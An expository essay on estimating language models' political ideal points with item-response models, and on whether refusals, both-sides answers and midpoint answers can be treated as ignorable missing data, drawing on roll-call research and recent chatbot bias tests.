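# Refusals, hedges and neutral answers as non-ignorable missing data in ideal-point estimates of language models

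## Ideal points and the problem of unanswered items

Ideal-point estimation is a family of statistical methods that turn a record of choices into positions on a scale. Political scientists developed it for legislatures, where the record is a table with a row for each legislator, a column for each bill, and a yea or nay in most of the cells. The analyst uses the pattern of agreement in the table to estimate a line, which usually runs from political left to right, and each legislator's position on it, called an ideal point. Researchers now apply the same methods to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They give several models political statements or survey questions, record which side each answer supports, and estimate each model's position.

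Language models often take no side on a question. A model may decline to give a view (a refusal), choose a neutral category (a midpoint answer), or set out opposing views without choosing between them (a both-sides answer, or hedge). Each of these non-answers leaves a missing entry in the table of responses. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) excluded four language models that refused more than a quarter of a Swiss political questionnaire; the highest refusal rate was 83.6%. Results also depend on how the analyst treats the missing entries. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), the slope that links the climate answers of Gemma, a Google model, to the user's political identity rises from 0.20 to 0.69 when refusals count as midpoint answers instead of being dropped.

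Whether an analyst can safely ignore a missing answer depends on why it is missing. Understanding this requires some knowledge of the ideal-point model, which estimates positions from answers.

### From a table of answers to a position

Call each question, statement or bill an item, and suppose that every item has two possible answers, one to the left of the other. The scaling model (as opposed to the language model under measurement) is an equation for the chance that a respondent gives the right answer, where "right" means right-wing and never "correct":

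Pr(right answer) = logistic(a × (position − b))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability. It equals one half at x = 0, approaching 0 as x falls and 1 as x rises. Negative positions are on the left and positive ones are on the right.

The item's difficulty, b, is the place on the scale where the two answers are equally likely. The term comes from educational testing, where the position is a pupil's ability and a harder question has a higher b. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply its answers separate respondents by position. With a = 2 and b = 0, a respondent at +0.5 gives the answer that is more common at higher positions 73% of the time, and a respondent at −0.5 gives it 27% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 56% and 44%, so the analyst learns much less about a respondent's position from an answer.

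The equation follows from a simple picture of voting. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, derive it from a legislator who picks the nearer of two outcomes. Put the outcome of a right vote at r and the outcome of a left vote at l, with r greater than l. The legislator's liking for an outcome falls with the square of its distance from the ideal point, and a random disturbance stands for everything that the scale leaves out. Apart from the disturbances, the legislator prefers r to l by

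(position − l)² − (position − r)² = 2(r − l) × (position − (r + l)/2)

and votes right when this amount plus the difference between the two disturbances is above zero. If each disturbance follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with spread s, their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the scaling model drops out with a = 2(r − l)/s and b = (r + l)/2. Difficulty is therefore the midpoint between the two outcomes. Discrimination is high when the outcomes lie far apart or the noise is small. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, start from the same picture with normal disturbances, which put the normal curve in place of the logistic one. Many authors multiply the bracket out and write a × position minus an intercept; the intercept divided by a is then the b used here.

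To estimate a position, the analyst runs the equation backwards and looks for the position that makes the observed answers most probable. Take three items, all with a = 2, whose difficulties are −1, 0 and +1. A respondent answers right, right, left. The product of the three probabilities is the likelihood, and it peaks at a position of 0.55. Now blank out one answer at a time:

| Item at −1 | Item at 0 | Item at +1 | Most likely position |
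| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | left | 0.55 |
| no answer | right | left | 0.50 |
| right | no answer | left | 0.00 |
| right | right | no answer | no finite value |

Losing the easy item at −1 hardly changes the estimate, but losing the only left answer leaves it with no finite value, because two right answers become more probable the further right the respondent stands. Bayesian versions of the scaling model prevent this with a prior, a distribution of plausible positions that the analyst chooses in advance. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would put the second estimate at about 0.57, though much of that figure would come from the prior rather than from the respondent's answers.

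The analyst rarely knows a and b beforehand, so they are usually estimated together with the positions. Clinton and colleagues count 1,168 unknowns for a Senate of 100 members and 534 votes.

An ideal-point estimate summarises behaviour. Clinton (2012), in *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics*, points out that we can infer from votes only the preferences that would rationalise them under the scaling model, and that party pressure can move a legislator's estimated position away from the true one. Likewise, a language model's estimated position describes the answers it gives under a particular set of prompts.

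### What the roll-call methods do with an abstention

Two methods dominate the study of recorded votes, which political scientists call roll calls. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced the first, NOMINATE, in the 1980s. DW-NOMINATE, a version that puts different Congresses on one scale, is the usual measure of American legislators' ideology. The second, the Bayesian method of Clinton and colleagues, is known by the name of its software, IDEAL.

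Both leave abstentions out. In *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, Poole, Lewis and colleagues write the likelihood as a product with one factor for each yea or nay, so abstentions don't affect it. Their worked example is the Senate that sat from 1967 to 1969, with 102 rows and 596 votes. Adding up their vote codes gives 30,978 yeas, 22,757 nays and 6,367 abstentions, so more than a tenth of the cells in which a member could have voted are left out.

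Clinton and Jackman (2009), in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, state the assumption that this default needs, which is that abstentions are "missing at random" in the technical sense. Their example of a case where it probably fails is the 2007 voting record of Barack Obama and John McCain, who were campaigning for the presidency. Of the 99 votes that *National Journal* had picked for its annual rating of senators, Obama missed a third and McCain 55.6%. The timing of votes is a political decision, so the bills that came up while the candidates were away may have differed from the rest. The short record also made Obama's estimated position sensitive to the prior. When Clinton and Jackman loosened their prior on the item parameters, his estimate drifted from −1.37 to −1.84, on a scale where one unit is the standard deviation across senators. McCain kept nearly the same rank throughout, although he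 had missed more votes. Obama's votes were relatively extreme, and an extreme record with gaps in it constrains the estimate only weakly.

The default does little harm overall in the US Congress. Clinton judges that legislators there miss so few votes that non-random abstention affects the estimates of only a few of them. He expects it to matter more in other settings, especially where people abstain to avoid taking a position. Rosas and Shomer (2008), in *Models of Nonresponse in Legislative Politics*, likewise found the assumption "not always easy to justify" and built a scaling model that treats voting and abstaining together. The case of language models that decline to discuss politics looks much more like these other settings than like Congress.

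### Anchoring, and two ways onto the scale

The equation does not determine the scale's origin, unit or direction. Adding 1 to every position and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, because position and difficulty enter the equation only through their difference. Doubling every position and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the probabilities unchanged. So does reversing the sign of every position, difficulty and discrimination, which swaps left and right. Collecting more answers would not identify the scale, so the analyst has to fix it by convention.

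Clinton and colleagues describe two ways to fix a one-dimensional scale. The analyst can set the positions of two legislators, such as the liberal senator Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1. Or the analyst can set the average position to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, but then the left and right ends of the scale could still be swapped. Users of the NOMINATE software prevent this by naming a legislator who belongs on the positive side.

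The meaning of a language model's ideal point depends on the choice of anchor. If an analyst sets the average position of twelve language models to 0, a model at 0 is average among those twelve, and it would still be at 0 if all twelve were well to the left of the public.

To compare a language model with people, the analyst can take a and b from human respondents who have already answered the items, hold those values fixed, and use the language model's answers only to find its position. Roll-call researchers do something similar when they place presidents among legislators. Clinton explains that scholars count a president's public stand on a bill as if it were a vote. The Senate table of Poole and colleagues, for example, has a row for President Lyndon Johnson, who had no vote there. One row in 102 can hardly move the item parameters, so the senators in effect set the scale on which the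 president is placed. But the analyst must then treat the stands that a president does not take as missing at random, and Clinton thinks it likely that presidents have strategic reasons for their silences. An item may also work differently for language models than for people. A statement that splits voters cleanly may split language models by some quirk of its wording, and then the human value of a is wrong for them.

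The alternative is to estimate a and b from the language models' own answers, which avoids assuming that items work the same way for people and language models. However, the resulting scale is only relative to the language models in the table, and there are usually few rows to estimate it from. A non-answer also removes more information here, because it affects what can be learned about the item as well as the respondent.

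### An application to language models

*When Models Refuse* (Kabir 2025, revised June 2026) estimates political positions from language models' own answers. The project began as *Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong 2025). Kabir put 126 political statements to two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, under nine conditions that combined each of three personas (the model's own, a liberal's and a conservative's) with each of three kinds of argument in the prompt (none, liberal and conservative). The persona instructions required a strict choice between A and B. Kabir coded liberal answers as 1, conservative answers as 0, and refusals or other failures to answer as "null", then used a multidimensional version of IDEAL to estimate each model's position in each condition.

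To validate the scaling model, Kabir fitted it to legislators' votes and compared the results with DW-NOMINATE. The project's web page, *Mapping LLM Ideology with Multidimensional IRT*, gives a correlation of 0.98 on the main dimension. With no legislators fixed as anchors, the solution could rotate freely, which made the second dimension unstable. Fixing a liberal at −2 and a conservative at +2 stabilized only the first dimension. Also fixing a third legislator, at 0 on the first dimension and +2 on the second, stabilized both.

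Kabir writes that the approach is "able to model Llama's selective refusal responses". The calculation does run when answers are missing, but the likelihood in the appendix includes probabilities only for yes and no, with no term for a null. Kabir does not say what happens to the nulls; presumably they are dropped, as abstentions are in roll-call work. The correlation of 0.98 does not show that dropping refusals is safe, because it comes from legislators' votes and not from a table in which refusals cluster in certain rows, as they do in Kabir's data. Llama refused often when told to answer as a conservative, most of all on socially contentious topics, while Gemma handled both personas readily.

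### When a gap is ignorable

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance that a value is missing. This classification goes back to Donald Rubin's 1976 work.

Answers are *missing completely at random* when the chance that an answer is missing does not depend on any answer, observed or not. Server timeouts that lose one reply in fifty would produce such gaps.

Answers are *missing at random* when the chance that an answer is missing may depend on what the analyst has observed but, given those observations, does not depend on what the answer would have been. Suppose a language model refuses every item whose text contains the word "abortion". The refused answers are missing at random in this technical sense, though not in the everyday one, because the analyst can see the wording and the model refuses whichever side it would have taken.

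Answers are *missing not at random* when the chance that an answer is missing depends on what it would have been, even after the analyst controls for everything observed. For example, a language model might answer when it would favour abortion rights and refuse when it would oppose them.

Clinton takes the roll-call assumption to mean that abstention is unrelated to both the issue and the legislator's ideal point. This is stricter than the scaling model requires. If every respondent is equally likely to skip a given item, the item gets fewer answers, but those that remain still follow the equation.

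Missing answers are ignorable when the analyst can leave them out of the likelihood without biasing the estimates. Two conditions together guarantee it. The answers must be missing at random. And the parameters that govern the gaps must be distinct from the parameters that govern the answers, so that learning how readily a respondent answers would reveal nothing about the respondent's position. The likelihood of the whole table, gaps included, then splits into two factors:

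Pr(observed answers | positions, item parameters) × Pr(pattern of gaps | observed answers, gap parameters)

Positions appear only in the factor for the answers, so the same positions maximise the product whatever value the factor for the gaps takes. The analyst therefore doesn't need to specify the gap factor. NOMINATE and IDEAL both rely on this shortcut.

### Position-dependent and answer-dependent non-answering

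Rubin's scheme classifies missingness by whether it depends on observed or missing data. An ideal point does not fit neatly into either category, because it is unobserved but every answer carries information about it. For scaling models, it is more useful to ask what else a non-answer depends on after conditioning on the ideal point and the item.

A respondent's suppressed answer is the side it would have taken on an item if it had taken one. Non-answering is position-dependent when its probability varies with the respondent's position but, for a given position and item, does not vary with the suppressed answer. It is answer-dependent when its probability varies with the suppressed answer even for a given position and item.

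A language model whose position is exactly at an item's difficulty would give 50 right-wing and 50 left-wing answers if it were asked the item 100 times and always took a side. If it refuses 40 times, the refusals may replace left-wing and right-wing answers equally, because language models in that part of the scale are reticent about politics in general. Or all 40 may replace right-wing answers, because its developer penalised right-wing statements during training.

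| | Right answers | Left answers | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If it always took a side | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Position-dependent refusing | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Answer-dependent refusing | 10 | 50 | 40 |

The refusal rate is the same in both cases. An analyst who leaves out the refusals still finds an even split under position-dependent refusing, but places the language model too far left under answer-dependent refusing.

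Non-answers that depend on a model's position are not strictly ignorable, although the harm is often mild. If the analyst treats each position as a fixed unknown, the answers are missing at random, but the parameters are no longer distinct, because the position also affects which answers are missing. The observed answers still follow the equation and can be used to estimate the true position. The analyst loses only the information about position that the refusals could have provided.

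The problem is worse if the analyst treats positions as draws from a population and averages over them, as is common in educational testing. A missing answer then gives some information about the position, and the position gives some information about what the answer would have been, so the answers are missing not at random by Rubin's definition. Estimates of a and b can also be distorted. When respondents on the right mostly skip an item, those who answer it no longer represent the population specified in the scaling model.

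Data from real language models rarely show whether refusals depend on the respondent's position or on the answer being withheld. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 1.6 times as often with a conservative persona as with a liberal one, and Llama 4 Scout refused 13% of the time with the conservative persona and 3% with the liberal. If each persona counts as a separate respondent, the chance of a refusal varies with position. But a conservative persona also has more right-leaning answers to withhold, so a model that withheld only right-leaning answers would produce the same pattern.

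A further experiment by Kabir suggests answer-dependence but does not establish it. Kabir pushed the internal activations of both language models in a conservative direction. Gemma gave steadily more conservative answers, whereas Llama mostly gave more refusals, which seemed to replace right-wing answers. Kabir attributes this to a lack of ability rather than a safety rule, arguing that Llama has too few internal features for conservative reasoning. Gemma's refusals also rose sharply when Kabir disabled 71 of its political features. If that explanation is correct, some refusals may not hide an opinion, and the suppressed answer is only the side that the language model would pick if forced to choose.

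## How language models refuse, hedge or choose the middle

Kabir coded every response that did not pick A or B as "null." A single code simplifies the calculation, but refusals, midpoint answers and both-sides answers have different causes, and the cause affects whether the analyst can ignore the missing data. A refusal triggered by a keyword is missing at random. A both-sides answer may be what the developer trained the model to give, in which case it is doubtful that the answer counts as missing data.

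### What produces each kind of non-answer

A language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text. Its developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good responses. Political refusals come mostly from this later stage, called post-training, or from separate filters around the model. *The politics of AI* (Brookings, 2023) describes filters that chatbot designers build in to guard against questions meant to draw out a political bias. Such refusals can disappear within weeks. In mid-April 2023, ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but not about former President Trump. By early May, it would write both.

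Developers have since begun to discourage refusals. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts declining to engage with a political question as one of five forms of political bias, unless the company's published rules for model behaviour justify the refusal. The list also includes presenting political opinions as the model's own, and covering only one side where several legitimate views exist. A response that scores well therefore has to engage with the question, give no opinion and cover each side, which is close to the definition of a both-sides answer. Anthropic similarly says it trains its Claude models to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality of analysis.

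OpenAI reports that political refusals are rare in its own models. It tested them on about 500 prompts, with a version of GPT-5 as the grader. It did not count refusals that were justified under its own rules, so the rate of all political refusals could be higher.

An instruction in the prompt can also make a model hedge. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared responses by 24 language models on 30 political topics. When told to be neutral, the models expressed more ambivalence and readers found the responses more neutral, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the fall in perceived left-wing slant was especially clear among Republicans. Only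 the instruction had changed, so the rate of hedging depends on the prompt as well as the model.

Midpoint answers depend most directly on the answer format, because a model can choose the middle only if the questionnaire offers it. On a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", a model that tends to avoid taking sides can pick "neither agree nor disagree". If that option is removed, it has to take a side or refuse. If it can write freely, it may present both sides instead. The refusal rate in one format is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

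Middle options are also ambiguous. If an item asks whether immigration should rise, fall or stay as it is, "stay as it is" is a policy that people can firmly support. On an agree–disagree item, a middle answer may express a moderate view or an unwillingness to reveal any view.

### The Washington Post test and its replication

The answer format can produce or suppress hedging. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* published Kevin Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*. The newspaper had asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the responses by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. Researchers had designed the questions, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

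The results differed widely between chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its responses and both sides in 17%. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* puts the left-only share at 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its responses and only the left side in 7%.

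The test produced 180 labels, 30 per chatbot, so each response is worth 3.3 percentage points of a chatbot's results. If an analyst fitted a scaling model to these labels and treated both-sides answers as missing, GPT-5.5 would have 24 left answers and one right answer. Gemini, which hedged most, would have only two answers, both left. Its likelihood would have no finite peak, so without a prior its estimated position would be the furthest left.

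The Post's instructions encouraged one-sided responses. They set a limit of 30 words, asked for ninth-grade English, banned the first person and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. An independent replicator put the questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 again. With the Post's instructions in place, GPT-5.5's results were similar to the Post's, and Claude's left-only share was 38.0%. The replicator then took the constraints away in steps:

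| Responses with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post's test | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit matters because 30 words leave little room for two sides of an argument. The ban on a title was more surprising. Its effect seemed larger than that of the reading level, although the difference was within the margin of error. The replicator suspects that the word "essay" was responsible, because essays often argue for one side.

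The format cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Gemini had the same 30-word limit in the Post's test and still presented both sides 93% of the time. The limit revealed a difference between chatbots that longer responses would have partly hidden.

The replicator left out the fringe questions without changing the format. This kept only contested questions, those for which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The rule excluded a question about using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. The percentages are consistent with 150 responses per model before this cut and 95 after it. If those counts are right, GPT-5.5 gave left-only responses to 16% of the contested questions (15 of 95) and 65% of the fringe ones (36 of 55). All 14 of Claude's left-only responses were to fringe questions.

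Both models mostly presented both sides of contested questions. They hedged far less on fringe questions, where taking a side gives an analyst little information. A fringe question, whose right-leaning answer puts off even most Republicans, has a high difficulty b. With a = 2 and b = +2, a respondent at −1 takes the left side 99.8% of the time, and a respondent at +1 still takes it 88% of the time. On a contested question with b = 0, the figures are 88% and 12%. A left answer to a fringe question therefore rules out only positions on the far right, whereas an answer to a contested question would show which side of the centre a model is probably on.

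The choice of questions can be disputed from both sides. Users can still receive left-only responses to fringe questions, and the 30% threshold is one of several possible choices. But some of the Post's questions were hard to score as left against right. One set government control of college courses against academic freedom, and many conservatives would deny that they oppose academic freedom. The Decoder also points out that the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with the scientific consensus.

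### How the labelling rule changes the answer

Free text has to pass through a label before it can enter the table of answers. Suppose the item is "The government should raise the minimum wage". A model writes that it has no political opinions, that supporters expect better pay for poor workers while opponents fear job losses, and that most recent research finds the losses to be small. Four reasonable rules give four labels to this invented response:

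| Labelling rule | Label | Entry in the table of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search the opening for refusal phrases | refusal | blank |
| Check which sides the text presents | both-sides answer | blank |
| Place the text on a five-point scale | midpoint answer | middle category |
| Judge where the text as a whole points | mild support | left |

One label can move an estimate a long way when there are few items. In the same three-item example, with a = 2 and difficulties of −1, 0 and +1, a respondent gives the right-wing answer to the lowest item and the left-wing answer to the highest. If the labeller leaves the middle answer blank, the respondent's most likely position is 0.00. If the labeller reads a mild left stance into that answer and codes it as left, the estimate moves to −0.55.

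The Post replication contains a real case of the same problem. The replicator had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the responses again under stricter rules. The percentages fit the 95 responses to contested questions:

| Label | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only left-leaning arguments | 15.8% | 0% |
| At least some preference for the left | 72.6% | 29.5% |
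| Left of centre overall | 67.4% | 15.8% |

GPT-5.5 presented both sides in 81.1% of these responses, so roughly 70% of its both-sides answers also leaned at least slightly left, compared with about 30% of Claude's. Most of the lean was mild. Only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's responses took a solidly left position, and none of Claude's did. Giving every both-sides answer the same code would hide much of the difference between the two models.

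Fable 5, the second judge, accepted about 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial labels. Most disputes were over responses that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. Fable 5 had counted some of these as presenting both sides.

A hedge can be hard to tell from a refusal. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 and Claude graded the same responses to 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. Such a response is in substance a refusal, although it contains none of the usual phrases of one. The disagreement between the two graders affected the score of Meta's Llama 4 most.

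Simple detectors do better on plain refusals than on rejected premises. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, compared an AI judge with a detector that looks for set phrases at the start of a response. The two agreed on 96.5% of responses about whether the model had refused, and on 96.4% about whether it had rejected the premise, for example by objecting that the events in the question never happened. The second figure is high partly because few responses reject the premise. Two labellers who ignored the text but used each label as often as the judge and the detector did would agree about 88% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 for refusals and 0.71 for rejected premises.

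A refusal detector can also have a political slant. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, noticed that LLM Guard, a popular detector, was more likely to flag a response as a refusal if it was about Trump than about Biden, so they replaced both names with letters before running it. Otherwise, the measured refusal rates would have differed between the two candidates even if the language models had refused equally often for both.

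### How common non-answers are, and where they fall

Language models differ widely in how often they answer survey questions. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 43 models from 2023 and 2024, which gave a valid response 66% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points across models. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, gave one 76% of the time, and closed models 45%. Peng and colleagues suggest that commercial developers had stricter guardrails. Where a question offered a neutral option, choosing it counted as a valid response, so these rates do not show how often models chose the middle.

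Newer models in that sample responded more often than older ones, which fits OpenAI's later report that refusals are rare. But the refusals on the Swiss questionnaire show that this trend does not hold for every model or questionnaire.

An overall rate does not reveal whether refusals depend on the side that an answer would favour. Paired prompts can. Abboud and colleagues wrote 61 hypothetical scenarios in which one country breaks international law at another's expense, and then swapped the countries. They asked each model to classify the act legally, to rate its severity, or to defend the aggressor or the target. The main comparison gave seven models 600 such pairs each, all involving countries in conflict or political tension. Three of the models refused less than 1% of the time. The other four differed in how their refusals fell:

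| Model (developer) | Responses that refuse fully | Pairs with exactly one full refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 21.1% | 3.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (MiniMax) | 20.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba) | 22.2% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 10.6% | 12.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B refuse almost equally often, about 42 and 44 times respectively in 200 responses to 100 pairs of prompts. In all but four of its refusals, GPT-OSS-120B also refuses when the two countries are swapped. Qwen3.5-122B refuses only one version of the pair in 18 of its refusals. The topic or task is enough to explain most of GPT-OSS-120B's refusals, while many of Qwen3.5-122B's depend on which country has which role.

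That does not necessarily mean that Qwen favours some countries. Abboud and colleagues found evidence that plausibility matters, at least when a model rejects the premise of a scenario. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of only one version in 22.3% of pairs. This share rose to 27.8% when the scenario was set in 2023, which the training data cover, and fell when the prompt asked the model to accept the stated facts. A model trained on reports of who attacked whom may accept one version and correct the other. Some mismatches may also reflect instability, because rewording a prompt's opening sentence changed the responses even when the countries stayed the same. The pairs swap countries rather than left and right, so they show that non-answers can depend on the side in a dispute but do not measure how often this happens with political positions.

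Including these refusals changed the study's measure of bias, which runs from 0 to 15 and rises as the two responses in a pair diverge. Qwen3.5-122B scored 4.96 on all pairs and 3.56 on pairs without a refusal. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score of the seven models, 2.87, partly because two matching refusals look even-handed.

Older evidence from American politics comes closer to left and right. Potter and colleagues asked 18 language models about Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics and repeated each question ten times. The models refused at these rates:

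| Request | Biden's policies | Trump's policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the policies | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Describe their positive effects | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Describe their negative effects | 35.6% | 16.9% |

The models complied with about 72% of requests for content favouring the right (praise of Trump or criticism of Biden) and about 84% of requests for praise of Biden or criticism of Trump. Most of the difference comes from requests for criticism, which the models were twice as likely to refuse when the target was Biden.

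These figures do not show that a model's decision to answer depends on what its answer would be. The prompt determines which side the response should favour, so the analyst knows the side and can adjust for it. On an ordinary item the model chooses the side, and a refusal leaves that choice unknown. A model that often refuses to praise Trump on request may also withhold right-wing answers on ordinary items, but the experiment did not test this.

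### Whether a both-sides answer is missing data

Treating a both-sides answer as missing data assumes that there is a left or right answer to recover. One can object that the both-sides answer is the model's answer. OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to give it, users receive it, and the conversation contains no other answer for the analyst to find. On this view, Gemini's 28 both-sides answers in the Post's test are observations of an even-handed chatbot, and an analyst who treats them as missing discards the main result and is left with only the two exceptions.

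The objection holds if the aim is to measure how a model ordinarily responds. Every response, including a refusal, then counts as data, and the analyst can report the share of each kind or grade how far each response leans. The prompts have to resemble real use. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* argues that a chatbot's effects depend on the model, what users ask and how they interact with it. A 30-word limit is a flaw in such a test because few people impose one when they ask about politics.

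A different aim is to find out which side a model takes when it must choose. Someone who uses a language model to sort petitions into "support" and "reject" needs one of those labels for each petition, so a balanced essay would not help. A model could present both sides in every conversation and still pick the left-wing option whenever a task required a choice. An ideal point could reveal this pattern, but the share of both-sides answers would not.

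The idea of a suppressed answer makes sense only when the target is the answer the language model would give if forced to choose. The language model doesn't have to choose consistently, because the scaling model requires only the probability of a right-leaning answer.

One objection to forcing a choice is that it creates a preference instead of revealing one. An even split over repeated trials would not support this objection, since the scaling model predicts such a split for a respondent at the item's difficulty. Forced answers that changed with the wording of the instruction or the order of the options would be a more serious problem. Each format would then have its own suppressed answer, and the analyst would have to say which one the ideal point describes.

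When GPT-5.5 hedges by presenting both sides of a contested question but favors the left, an analyst of ordinary responses can record a mild left stance. For an analyst of forced choices, the same answer is only suggestive evidence, because a language model that leans left in an essay might still choose the right-wing option when it has to pick one. A scaling model can also estimate whether a language model answers separately from which side it takes. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) does this with a separate stage for avoidance.

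## Why legislators abstain, and which reasons carry over to language models

A scaling model with a separate stage for avoidance needs an assumption about why respondents avoid an item. Research on legislatures offers three main explanations for informative abstentions. A legislator may be indifferent, because the two outcomes seem about equally good to her. She may be alienated, because both are too far from what she wants. Or she may answer to competing principals, such as a party and a constituency that want opposite votes, so abstaining is safest.

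### Indifference and alienation as rules

Indifference and alienation translate into simple rules on a legislator's utility, which in the spatial picture of voting falls with the square of an outcome's distance from her ideal point. Put the outcome of a right vote at +1 and the outcome of a left vote at −1, and leave the random disturbances aside for now. The right outcome gives a legislator at position x a utility of −(x − 1)², and the left outcome gives her −(x + 1)². The right outcome is therefore better by

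(x + 1)² − (x − 1)² = 4x

Suppose a vote is between outcomes at −1 and +1, and a legislator's utility from each outcome is minus its squared distance from her ideal point. Under the indifference rule, she abstains when the two utilities are close. If the cut-off is a difference of 2, legislators between −0.5 and +0.5 abstain. Under the alienation rule, she abstains when even the better outcome gives her low enough utility. If the cut-off is a utility of −1, legislators below −2 or above +2 abstain, because the nearer outcome is more than one unit away.

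| Position | Utility of right outcome | Utility of left outcome | Difference | Indifference rule | Alienation rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.25 | −0.56 | −1.56 | 1 | abstains | votes right |
| +1 | 0 | −4 | 4 | votes right | votes right |
| +2.5 | −2.25 | −12.25 | 10 | votes right | abstains |

A missing vote can thus come from a centrist or an extremist, and alienation alone can produce both. With a cut-off of −0.25 instead of −1, legislators abstain if they are more than half a unit from the nearer outcome, which includes anyone below −1.5, above +1.5, or between −0.5 and +0.5.

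Alienation is hard to reconcile with quadratic utility. The legislator at +2.5 has more at stake than the one at +1 (a difference of 10 against 4), but she is the one who abstains. NOMINATE uses a bell-shaped utility curve, which flattens out far from the ideal point, so two distant outcomes both have utility near zero. With the curve exp(−distance²/2), the right-hand outcome is better by 0.86 for a legislator at +1 but by only 0.13 for one at +3, about the same as for one at +0.11. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, note more generally that extremists under NOMINATE can be more indifferent than members in the middle. With that curve, indifference alone could explain abstentions both at the centre and at the extremes.

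### What each reason does to the estimate

The random disturbances matter once the analyst asks whether these abstentions are safe to leave out. Give them a spread of 1, so that the bill has a discrimination of 4 and a difficulty of 0. On 1,000 such bills, a legislator at +0.5 would vote right 881 times and left 119 times. Now suppose that she abstains whenever the difference in utility, disturbances included, is smaller than 2 in size:

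| | Right votes | Left votes | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If she always voted | 881 | 119 | 0 |
| If she abstains when nearly indifferent | 500 | 18 | 482 |

Most of the left votes she would cast are on bills where she only narrowly prefers the left outcome, and those are the bills she abstains on. An analyst who knows the item parameters and drops the abstentions sees 97% right votes instead of 88%, and places her at +0.83 instead of +0.5. Abstention from this kind of indifference is answer-dependent, and it pushes estimates away from the item's difficulty. If the analyst has to estimate the item parameters from the same record, part of the distortion shows up as an overestimate of discrimination.

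Alienation is less harmful. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, as in the derivation of the logistic scaling model, the utility of the preferred outcome is independent of which outcome that is. Alienation then removes the same share of left votes as of right votes at any position. The abstention rate depends on position, but the remaining votes still follow the model's equation. With normal disturbances, the independence is no longer exact.

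Abstentions caused by competing principals can move an estimate in either direction. Suppose a member of a left-wing party represents a conservative district. Without pressure, she would vote left on 70 of 100 bills and right on 30, which with the same item parameters puts her at −0.21. If she fears her party more than her voters, she may skip 20 of the 30 votes on which she would have defected. Her record is then 70 to 10, and her estimated position moves left to −0.49. If she fears her voters more, she may skip 40 of her 70 left votes. Her record is then 30 to 30, and her estimated position moves right to 0. The analyst would have to know which principal she fears more before correcting the estimate.

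### Abstention in real legislatures

A high rate of missing votes is weak evidence of strategic abstention, because legislators miss many votes for other reasons. In *Compensation, Opportunity, and Information*, Fortunato and Provins (2017) also list lack of information and absence from the chamber. They report that in 1999–2000, members of the Alabama House took no position on more than 24% of roll calls, while members of the Wisconsin House voted on more than 99%. They argue that legislators vote when they are willing and able both to attend and to work out which position to take, so the paper focuses on legislators' pay, their chances of outside work and their sources of information. They test this account on over seven million voting opportunities in 99 American state chambers.

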